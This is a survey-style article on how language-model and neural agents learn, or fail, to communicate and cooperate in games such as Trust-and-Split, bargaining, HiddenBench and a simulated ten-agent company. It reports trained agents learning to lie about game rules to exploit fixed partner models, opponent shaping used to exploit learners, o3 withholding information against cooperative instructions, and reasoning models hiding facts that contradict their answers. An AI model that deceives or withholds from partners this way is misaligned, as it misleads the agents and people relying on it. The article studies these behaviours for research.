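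The agents' behaviour resembles tit-for-tat. In one game reproduced in the paper, Bob claims ten coins in round 6 although he has lost. Alice, the Advantage Alignment agent, does the same in round 7. Bob gives way in round 8, and in round 9 Alice loses with paper against his scissors and claims nothing.

The trained agents are less forgiving than literal tit-for-tat would be. A greedy player that wins a round claims all ten coins, but so does a cooperative one, so a partner that looked only at the previous round would forgive a greedy player each time it won. Over ten rounds, the greedy player would then average about 41 points. The table shows 30.0, which is what it would get if its partner gave way only in the first round. The trained agents must therefore be using information from earlier rounds or from the messages.

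### Telling a model to reciprocate

Describing tit-for-tat in a prompt would take much less compute than training. Piche and colleagues wrote such prompts for all three games as a baseline. In the Trust-and-Split version, a cooperator is honest and leaves the ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, while a defector lies about its hand and claims them all. The model must start by cooperating and defect after any round in which the other agent "lied or defected".

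Two copies that followed these instructions exactly would average 50 points each, more than Advantage Alignment agents achieve. But the definitions don't quite cover the agents that naive training produces. An agent that truthfully reports a losing hand and then claims every coin has neither cooperated nor lied. If a model treats this as defection, it will still forgive its partner after every round the partner wins. If it doesn't, it will never punish the greedy agent, which will average 52.5. Even a simple rule of reciprocity takes some care to state when players have private information, because the same claim can be fair in one round and greedy in the next.

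### Lying to a partner that does not learn

In greedy self-play, agents lost nothing by being honest, because lying to a partner that ignored messages could not increase their reward. Piche and colleagues also trained agents against partners that did not change during training, and found that lying to these partners did increase reward.

One of these partners was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model many times larger than the trained models, run at its low reasoning setting. The learning agent, which used the naive method, learned to misstate which hand beats which in rock-paper-scissors. It would claim the more valuable position under these false rules, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept the claim and let it have the coins. In one example the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it.

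This lie is odd by the standards of cheap-talk theory, which concerns claims the listener can't check. A player can't see its partner's hand, but it can easily check whether rock beats paper. The lie should have had no effect, but it worked because the listener didn't use its knowledge of the rules. A lie about the rules may also suit the game better because, unlike a lie about one's hand, it isn't exposed after the round and isn't risky for the player who speaks first.

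The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The learning agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, did poorly at first but began to exploit its partner after about 150 training steps. From then on its reward rose and GPT-5 nano's fell. The researchers ran this experiment only once, because it cost about $300 in fees. Both results depend on the partner being unable to learn. A partner that updated its behaviour would presumably stop believing such claims, just as the agents in naive self-play stopped acting on messages altogether.

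When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the naive learner ended up cooperating across six runs. It was still maximising only its own reward, but this partner retaliated against greed, so cooperating earned more reward. The researchers had trained eight Advantage Alignment agents, but these runs used only the six that had learned to cooperate.

### Failed runs and later attempts

The other two agents had become greedy. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a technical fault. Language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute updates, and in the failed runs the two programs came to assign different probabilities to the same text. The updates got worse, the agents' language drifted, and they increasingly failed to write their claims in the required format. If the reported average of 41.6 comes from eight agents each playing a copy of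 itself, the six successful ones must have averaged about 46. The method would then be better than the average suggests when it works, but less reliable. Training on another open model, Olmo 3, diverged.

An attempt to replicate the original small-network result also failed. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, wanted to include Advantage Alignment in a tournament of training methods, so they first tried to reproduce the tit-for-tat behaviour that Duque and colleagues had found in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They failed on all six seeds and left the method out. Duque and colleagues had not published the code or payoffs for that experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on the code of a related one and tried two sets of payoffs. The failure could be due to a missing detail, but it is still a reason for caution about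 how easily others can get the method to work. Outsiders have not yet tested the Trust-and-Split results, although Piche and colleagues released code for them.

Advantage Alignment needs both agents' rewards during training. These are easy to obtain in self-play, but it is hard to imagine competing companies sharing them. Lee and colleagues avoid this requirement at deployment by using another learning process to discover an update rule in advance. The rule then uses only the agent's own experience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies using this rule cooperate with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, however, the rule leads the partner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while the agent itself cooperates in only 16.4%. Influencing what a partner learns can therefore support exploitation as well as reciprocity. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper by Segura,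 Hailes and Musolesi, likewise shows language models steering other learners into exploitable positions in repeated games with small payoff tables.

All the Trust-and-Split experiments have two players. The formula extends easily to more, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does this by summing the extra term over all the other agents. Duque and colleagues had already trained small networks in a seven-player apple-harvesting game, where their best agent out of ten seeds clearly outscored every other method. But punishing one greedy agent without hurting the rest becomes harder with more players, and nobody has shown that language models can learn to do this through messages. The language models that learned in these experiments are also small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how much larger ones would respond to the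 same training.

The extra term may not be necessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used ordinary methods to train small networks on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each agent trying to raise only its own reward. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy picked at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner or when the researchers told them whom they were facing.

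Weis and colleagues explain this in steps that they tested separately. An agent that faces many different strategies learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Adapting leaves it open to extortion, because a partner can make cooperation the agent's best response and then take more than a fair share. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and further training leads both to cooperate.

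This need not conflict with the ablation in which a buffer of past opponents failed to produce cooperation. A buffer holds only earlier versions of a single agent, which becomes greedy under naive training. Random strategies include some that reciprocate and some that never retaliate, so an agent has to pay attention to what its partner does. A similar mix of partners in Trust-and-Split might give agents a reason to pay attention to messages too, but Weis and colleagues used a game without messages.

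## Bargaining over items of hidden value: small networks that invent their own signals

The players in Trust-and-Split already know English when their training begins. An older line of research starts with small neural networks that know no language, gives them meaningless symbols, and tests whether they learn to use the symbols. Cao and colleagues did this in 2018 with a bargaining game. The networks gave the symbols meanings only when they shared a goal, not when they were selfish, which the researchers took as evidence that language needs cooperation. Silent players can do almost as well in this game even though each player's values are hidden from the other, so designers can't rely on hidden values alone to make communication essential.

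### The game

Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately learns what one unit of each item is worth to it, a whole number from 0 to 10. The agents then take turns, and each can either propose how many of each item it would keep or end the game by accepting its partner's latest proposal. If the turns run out, neither agent gets anything.

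A fixed limit of ten turns favoured the agent that moved first. It could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, which its partner had to accept or get nothing. Under this limit, selfish agents that could see each other's proposals used 9.99 turns on average. Cao and colleagues therefore drew a new limit between 4 and 10 turns for each game, to make waiting risky.

The researchers could open or close two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent what its partner proposes, and a proposal is binding once the partner accepts it. The symbol channel carries strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. The strings are cheap talk and have no built-in connection to the proposals. When the proposal channel is closed, proposals still decide who gets what, but an agent that accepts one does so without seeing it.

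Some agents learned to raise their own points. Others, which Cao and colleagues call prosocial, learned to raise the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the average total as a share of the highest possible total, over 20 training runs:

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals | 0.81 to 0.95 in the middle half of games | 0.93 |
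| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents bargained fairly well when they could see each other's proposals, but with symbols alone they did no better than when they could not communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and they asked for the whole pool on every turn.

The rules account for this, because a selfish agent has no reason to leave anything for a partner that can't see its proposal. An item is worth 5 points on average to an agent picked at random, while the larger of the two agents' values averages 6.82. A pair in which one agent takes everything should therefore reach about 73% of the maximum, or 80% if that agent leaves behind the items it values at zero. The measured scores of 0.75 and 0.77 lie between these figures.

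In one of the games that Cao and colleagues reproduce, two prosocial agents divided four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 1, 7 and 9 points each, and agent B at 7, 0 and 10. A opened by sending the symbol 3 six times, and its hidden proposal was to keep the cherries and the strawberry, which would have given the two agents a combined 72 points. B replied with the string 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. A sent the same message again but now proposed to keep only the cherries. The strawberry went to B, which valued it slightly more, and the total rose to 73, the highest possible.

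A's string never changed, so only B's could have carried information. In general, too, B's messages carried most of the information. Cao and colleagues trained separate networks to predict each agent's values from the messages, and the predictions were correct 81% of the time for B but only 26% for A, where chance was 20%. One informative speaker is enough, because the listener then knows both sets of values and can work out the best split by itself. When the agents were selfish, the predictions were barely better than chance for either agent.

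### How silent agents get so close

B's message added one point out of 73. A had already found almost the best split by looking at its own values, and the same method works in most games. Suppose one agent divides the pool alone and wants the highest total. It doesn't know what an item is worth to its partner, but the average is 5, so it should keep whatever it values at 5 or more and give away the rest. It keeps an item with probability 6/11, and the items it keeps are worth 7.5 to it on average. Items it gives away are worth 5 on average to the partner. The expected value per item is

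$$\tfrac{6}{11}\times 7.5+\tfrac{5}{11}\times 5\approx 6.36,$$

which is 93% of the 6.82 that perfect information would bring.

The agents can improve on this without messages, because either can divide the pool. After A makes its hidden proposal, B can accept it or make its own by the same rule. B should make its own when most of its values are close to 0 or 10, since it can then be fairly sure which agent should get each item. A silent pair using this method gets about 96% of the maximum. Cao and colleagues do not describe their silent agents' strategy, but their games lasted 2.27 turns on average, which would fit B usually accepting on turn 2 and sometimes dividing the pool itself.

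So talking can add at most about 4% of the maximum here, compared with 44% in Trust-and-Split, where players can't tell from their own hands who has won. Hidden values make communication necessary only if an agent's own value is a poor guide to who should get the item. A bigger pool would not raise the 4% limit, because the rule of keeping whatever is worth 5 or more works on each item separately.

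The score that researchers measure for silent agents can be far below the best that silent agents could achieve. With the fixed limit of ten turns, silent prosocial agents averaged 0.85, although at least three-quarters of their games scored 0.90 or more. A few games must have gone very badly, presumably because the agents failed to agree in time. Silent selfish agents averaged 0.23, and with symbols they reached 0.74. Channel ablation would show a huge improvement from the symbols, but 0.74 is about what a pair gets when one agent takes everything. The symbols may have helped the agents finish their games without conveying anything about how each agent valued the items.

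Language models can also do badly without communicating for reasons that have little to do with missing information. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compares pairs of models that talk before submitting their allocations with pairs that don't. In competitive conditions, talking raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. But the silent pairs asked for more than the supply in about four rounds out of five, which they could have avoided without talking if each agent had asked for no more than half. These models needed communication in practice, but whether the rules of the game make it necessary has to be calculated separately.

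### Whether selfish agents can develop a language

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Their results gave this some support, since their selfish and prosocial agents differed only in their rewards. But they tested only the two extremes, pure self-interest and a fully shared goal. They also cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that communication stops once interests diverge by any finite amount, whereas Crawford and Sobel's theorem allows vague messages as long as the conflict is small.

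The symbols-only condition was also particularly hard for selfish agents. An agent earns most by claiming every item it values, whatever it hears about its partner's values, so it has no use for the information. A speaker could promise to leave some cherries, but the partner can't check the promise before accepting. The agents also don't remember earlier games, so they can't punish a broken promise.

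*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, studies the range between the extremes, using a game with one sender and one receiver whose interests conflict to varying degrees. Agents trained with standard methods communicated under partial conflict, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. In the bargaining game, the researchers could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel. When agents could mask their proposals, agent A did so, which suggests that it had nothing to gain by showing them. After the researchers changed the rule for ending a negotiation, selfish agents began to communicate. On this evidence, communication requires that both agents benefit from it, which is a much weaker condition than sharing a goal.

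*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), an economics paper, reports a result that points the same way. It puts a simple learning program in the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. The receiver, unrealistically, knows how the program currently chooses messages and always responds in the best way. When the sender's payoff favors higher actions than the receiver's does, the sender never settles on a fixed code. It keeps switching to the message for the next number up, the receiver adjusts, and the meanings drift in a cycle. In simulations the messages remained very informative for all but the highest numbers, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original theory, even though the sender is entirely selfish.

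Agents can also fail to develop a language when their interests don't prevent it. Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists ask whether informative communication would sustain itself, while machine-learning researchers ask whether training will find a useful code. Cao and colleagues ran into this training problem when they trained one agent with a community of ten others. Even when that agent and five of its partners were prosocial, a language emerged in only one of the settings they tried. A shared goal is therefore not sufficient for language, and the later experiments suggest that it isn't necessary either.

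Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents might learn to communicate if they met repeatedly, because a partner could then punish a message that did not match the proposal. Repetition alone is evidently not enough, since selfish agents in Trust-and-Split play ten rounds together and still end up ignoring the messages they receive.

### How to tell whether messages do anything

To tell whether networks are communicating, researchers often look for patterns in their messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that such patterns can appear even when the receiver ignores the messages. The paper is the source of the two checks that Lazaridou and Baroni recommend, positive signalling (for the sender) and positive listening (for the receiver).

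Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on small payoff tables like that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged one symbol each and then acted. The symbols appeared to signal the sender's next action. The researchers then trained new pairs in which a random symbol replaced every message before it arrived. The senders' original symbols predicted their actions just as well, even though the other agent never saw them.

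The next table gives a measure of how well an agent's symbol predicts its own next action, where 0 means not at all:

| Training condition | 2 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Messages replaced by random symbols | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The pattern arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To act well, those layers have to sort situations by which action is best, and any message computed from them will tend to reflect that sorting, even if the weights that produce the message are random. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the pattern almost vanished. The receivers also had little to gain from the messages, because they could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs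 alone.

A test for listening has to intervene on the message. Lowe and colleagues freeze a situation, feed the receiver each possible message in turn and record how its choice changes. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that the sender would send message $m$, let $\pi(a\mid o,m)$ be the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ after observing $o$ and hearing $m$, and let $\bar\pi(a\mid o)$ be the average of that probability over all messages. The influence of the messages in that situation is

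$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

The measure is zero if the receiver would act the same way whatever message it received. In the trained pairs, it was at or very near its minimum in 89% of games with two actions each and in 99.9% of games with eight.

Correlation can also miss communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always plays the best response. With random payoffs, each of the listener's two actions is the best response to a given announcement about half the time. Averaged over many games, the announcement and the response look unrelated, although the listener relies on every message.

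Lowe and colleagues also warn against cutting the channel of trained agents. Neural networks often fail when their inputs change in unfamiliar ways, so the agents' score may drop even if the messages carried no information. They are more comfortable comparing agents trained with and without a channel, and regard a higher reward with the channel as strong evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious about this, and the jump from 0.23 to 0.74 in the ten-turn bargaining game suggests that their caution is justified.

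Positive listening does not guarantee that the listener benefits. *Emergent Communication under Competition* therefore distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a sender gains by changing the receiver's behaviour at the receiver's expense. The language models that accepted false rules of rock-paper-scissors are an example of listening that did not benefit the listener.

### Rewarding influence in Cleanup and Harvest

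Selfish agents may not find a use for their symbols on their own, so researchers can reward them when their messages influence other agents. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) did this in two games in which five agents move around a map collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, where they can't collect any. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast.

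Agents with a communication channel but no special reward showed almost no sign of coordinating through it. Jaques and colleagues then gave the part of the network that chooses symbols a bonus for changing what other agents did. Listeners still learned only from the apples they collected, so they should heed a message only if it helped them collect more. Agents that were influenced by messages more often tended to collect more reward. The researchers add that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar would lose its influence over time.

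| Agents | Cleanup, total reward | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish training, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus for influence through movement, no messages | 190 | 1,073 |

The bonus roughly doubled the total in both games, but agents did even better when they earned it through their movements instead of by sending symbols. In one Cleanup game, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that couldn't see the apples could tell from the agent's movements whether there were any. These results are good evidence that rewarding influence helps, but they give no evidence that the games require a message channel.

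In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) moved the communication into training. Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for every other agent, chosen to serve the suggesting agent's interests. The agents exchange these suggestions between updates, and the training objective penalises an agent for departing from the policies others suggest for it. In smaller versions of Cleanup and Harvest, this worked about as well as methods in which agents share their value estimates or policy parameters. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the penalties.

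The suggestions are not cheap talk, because the penalty gives each agent a reason to follow them that a purely selfish agent would lack. After training, the agents act without exchanging suggestions. Jin and colleagues assume that every agent shares its suggestions truthfully, and leave deceptive suggestions to future work.

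## Tasks that need shared information but involve no conflict of interest

When agents in a bargaining game fail to share what they know, the cause could be selfishness or incompetence. Researchers can rule out selfishness by giving every agent the same goal and ensuring that helping doesn't lower an agent's own score. Such a game is not a social dilemma, because nobody gains by holding back, but the agents still need to communicate to score well.

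### Ten agents who can help each other for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, simulated a company staffed by ten copies of one language model. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each piece starts with a single agent. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces picked at random. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, all without limit. Senders keep a copy of what they send. The game lasts 20 rounds, and every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

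An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for sending a piece of information. A purely selfish agent would therefore be indifferent between helping and refusing, while an agent that followed its instructions would always help.

Communication is necessary by the rules. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already holds all four for a given task is

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{100}{4}=\frac{210}{3{,}921{,}225},$$

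or about 1 in 18,700. Agents that sent each other nothing would almost never finish a task.

Yadav and colleagues compared the models with a simple routine that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits as soon as possible. An agent following it makes its requests in one round and submits in the next, so it completes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The routine averaged 204 in simulation because copies of the pieces spread and agents sometimes already had what a new task required.

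The rules seem to allow a much higher total, because agents can also send pieces that nobody has requested. If they all sent everything to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every remaining round, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380. The scores below are therefore percentages of what a sensible routine achieves, not of the best possible score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the routine's total and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model, reached only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general capability was almost unrelated to performance (a correlation of 0.16), although eight models are too few to establish whether the two are related. All eight date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

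### Unwilling or unable

Agents could score low because they refused requests or because they failed to make them. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software requests every missing piece of information and the agents decide whether to answer. In the other, it truthfully answers every request, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

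| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash helps when asked but is bad at asking. By contrast, o3 does nearly everything right when answers come automatically but gets very little right when it has to supply them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information.

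The evidence is strongest for o3. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding, bargaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. None of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. But some of o3's reluctance to share may have come from a misunderstanding. In one note, it planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. The instructions printed in the paper don't mention that senders keep a copy, although an agent could work this out from the directory.

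"Unwilling" describes o3-mini poorly. In the normal game it answered 95% of requests and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over making requests, and reluctance to share doesn't explain that drop, because requesting is a separate job from sharing. Agents still had to submit their own tasks in this version, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it could have. So the experiment does not separate willingness from ability as cleanly as its design suggests.

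Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. One told the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Another paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, which nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. The bonus is a tenth of a task's value, but an agent that supplies all four pieces for a task collects $4,000. GPT-5-mini had seemed unwilling to cooperate, but the instructions helped it more than payment did, so it may not have understood what cooperating involved.

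The last remedy hid the other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes, in case comparisons were making agents competitive. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Hidden profiles

Unlike the agents in this company, people in a meeting usually can't look up who holds each piece of information, and they may not realise that they know something the others don't. In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus built this difficulty into an experimental design now called a hidden profile. A group has to choose between several options. Everyone receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also receives private facts. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts.

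*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. The shared facts make a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge look attractive, while a hill offers a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each leader also has a clue that doesn't rule out any route by itself. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water, which together rule out the bridge. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck, which together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the hill, which has a driveway as well as trails.

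Li and colleagues collected 65 such tasks into a benchmark called HiddenBench. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of human groups and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and one agent's clue.

Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion. People find these tasks hard too. On the three handwritten tasks, discussion raised the share of people who answered correctly from 12.5% to 38.5%, but 60.4% were right when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% on the same tasks and scored 73.3% with all the facts.

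To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then weigh the evidence | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts are all disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

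The agents can evidently combine the clues once they have them, but they fail to mention them to each other. Each agent has just one private fact and, on average, about four shared ones, so it could list everything it knows in a short paragraph. The standard prompt, however, asks for only one or two sentences per message. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three handwritten tasks, accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20.

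### Newer models and what keeps the clues private

Newer models still have this problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HiddenBench. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents were right 43.1% of the time after ordinary discussion, and 95.4% of the time when every member had all the facts and the group voted without discussion. The paper then added a controller that monitors the discussion and chooses who speaks next and what to ask them. It can challenge a favoured answer that lacks support, or ask the agent that has said least for new facts. With a controller that followed fixed rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task. Of the controller's possible actions, removing the one that prompts quiet agents hurt performance most.

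Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. The true rate is probably higher, because the count relied on matching text and would have missed paraphrases. The groups voted correctly in 24.6% of discussions. A separate copy of the model that read the whole transcript was correct 25.6% of the time, while one that saw only the question and the options was correct 35.9% of the time. Random guessing would get about 33%, since 59 of the tasks have three options and six have four. The discussions lowered accuracy because they mostly repeated facts chosen to mislead.

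Conformity is another possible cause. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which only a few agents have the right answer. Let $c$ be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and $a$ the probability that it then comes to believe that answer. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which openly stated disagreement leads agents to correct themselves. In each round, the number of agents who are right grows by a factor of

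$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma .$$

The minority can win only if this exceeds 1, which requires $c<\gamma/(\gamma+a)$. For example, with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the group can recover only if dissenters hide their view less than about 55% of the time.

In tests with nine language models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its own threshold, as the theoretical model predicts. Asking agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less often. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini improved. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were already stating their private answers. They also found that reasoning models disclose facts that support their own answer and withhold facts that contradict it, so an agent can state its opinion openly and still leave out the fact that would change the others' minds.

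### Which information has to be passed on

Even an honest, well-calibrated estimate may tell other agents nothing. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which was delivered. If all the combinations are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates tells neither agent anything new, but exchanging the connector types shows them whether the delivery matches the order. Estimates are enough in other cases, such as when several sensors give independent readings of the same machine.

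In a larger version with 60 test cases, the best way of combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications themselves gave all 60.

An agent may also not know which of its facts matter until someone asks. Suppose one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry is needed. If the table's owner speaks first, it has to send all 64 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1. Chu and Shen tested this with Qwen3.5 models, using tables of 16 or 64 entries and messages limited to 64 tokens (word fragments). Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, compared with 74 when the owner sent as many entries as would fit. The advantage disappeared when the owner used a compact code that fitted the whole table into the limit.

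Imel and colleagues tested rules for choosing which facts to keep for a final decision maker. One rule, which the results from HiddenBench might suggest, is to keep the facts that few agents know. On HiddenBench, a small Qwen model given only the private facts was right 91% of the time, well above its score with all the facts. This works because the shared facts in HiddenBench are always misleading. When the researchers wrote tasks in which either shared or private facts could mislead, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping random ones. Keeping only relevant facts also had a weakness, because a misleading fact can be relevant.

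### Teams that work from real documents

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the team tasks in *TeamGym* from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they looked for a set of facts that is enough to make the right decision, but not if any one is missing. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when team members each had only some of these facts than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts in documents.

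More communication can raise or lower a team's success rate. On two sets of legal tasks, raising the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55% to 79%. On a set of tax problems, however, some team members had documents that contained none of the necessary facts, and deleting their messages before the final decision increased the success rate from 21% to 69%.

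A team can reach the right decision without pooling all its information, because the decision may depend on only part of it. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split reliable information among agents, then checked both the agents' answer and their shared account of the facts. The quality of the account was about 34% lower than that of a system with all the information, but the answers were only 7% to 12% less accurate.

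Park and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on team tasks, with a reward that depended only on the team's final decision. On financial questions for teams of four, which it had not seen in training, its average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In one of the training runs, the share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, although nothing directly rewarded speaking. Every member benefits in these tasks if the team uses the information, unlike in Trust-and-Split, where agents trained on their own rewards ended up ignoring what they heard. But getting everyone to speak does not always raise the score much. In another experiment, the researchers trained a coordinator and its team on contracts and then tested them on merger agreements. After training, the coordinator questioned every member in all 26 cases, up from 20, but the average score rose only from 5.1%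 to 5.6%.

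## When finding and passing on information costs the speaker: the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Agents in the simulated company already had the information others needed and could send it without losing anything. Often, though, someone must first do work to get the information, such as checking a calculation or reading a long contract, and that work mainly benefits someone else. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game for language models around this problem. Some of the models learned to win without exchanging any information, so the game also shows how easily the need to communicate can disappear.

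### Moral hazard in teams

Economists speak of moral hazard when effort is costly to the person who makes it and hard for others to observe. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this problem among people who work together. Suppose two partners split their firm's income equally, and each can do a job that adds 10 to that income but costs them 6 in effort. If both work, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4. A partner who slacks while the other works gets 5. Both slack and get nothing, because a partner who does the job receives only 5 of the 10 it adds, which is less than the 6 it costs them.

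In this model, pay can depend only on the team's total output because nobody can observe individual effort, as Border explains in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. If the partners must also divide exactly what they earn, they can't both receive the full 10 that their own job adds. Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider run a scheme that does not balance the budget. For example, the partners might split the income if it reaches 20, while the outsider keeps everything if it falls short. A partner who slacks then gets 0 instead of 4. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that this remedy does not generally work when the team members dislike risk.

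### The game

In the two-agent version of Malenfant's game, each agent has a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, and one is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one it is. In one example, the cases look like this:

| | Visible values | Unsafe option | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's case** | A 13, C 8, B 6, D 2 | A | C |
| **Agent 2's case** | C 11, A 10, D 7, B 5 | C | A |

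After seeing their own values, the agents go through three stages:

1. **Work.** Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, or queries. Querying reveals the unsafe option in the other agent's case, but it costs a fee and the agent gives up the reward for the easy question.
2. **Note.** An agent that queried can post a warning on a public board, such as that option C is unsafe in case 2. The notes are anonymous.
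3. **Final choice.** Each agent reads the board and picks an option in its own case. The correct choice is the safe option with the highest value.

The score, averaged over the agents, is

$$R = 0.35\,\bar L + 0.15\,\bar F + 0.50\,T - k\,\bar Q .$$

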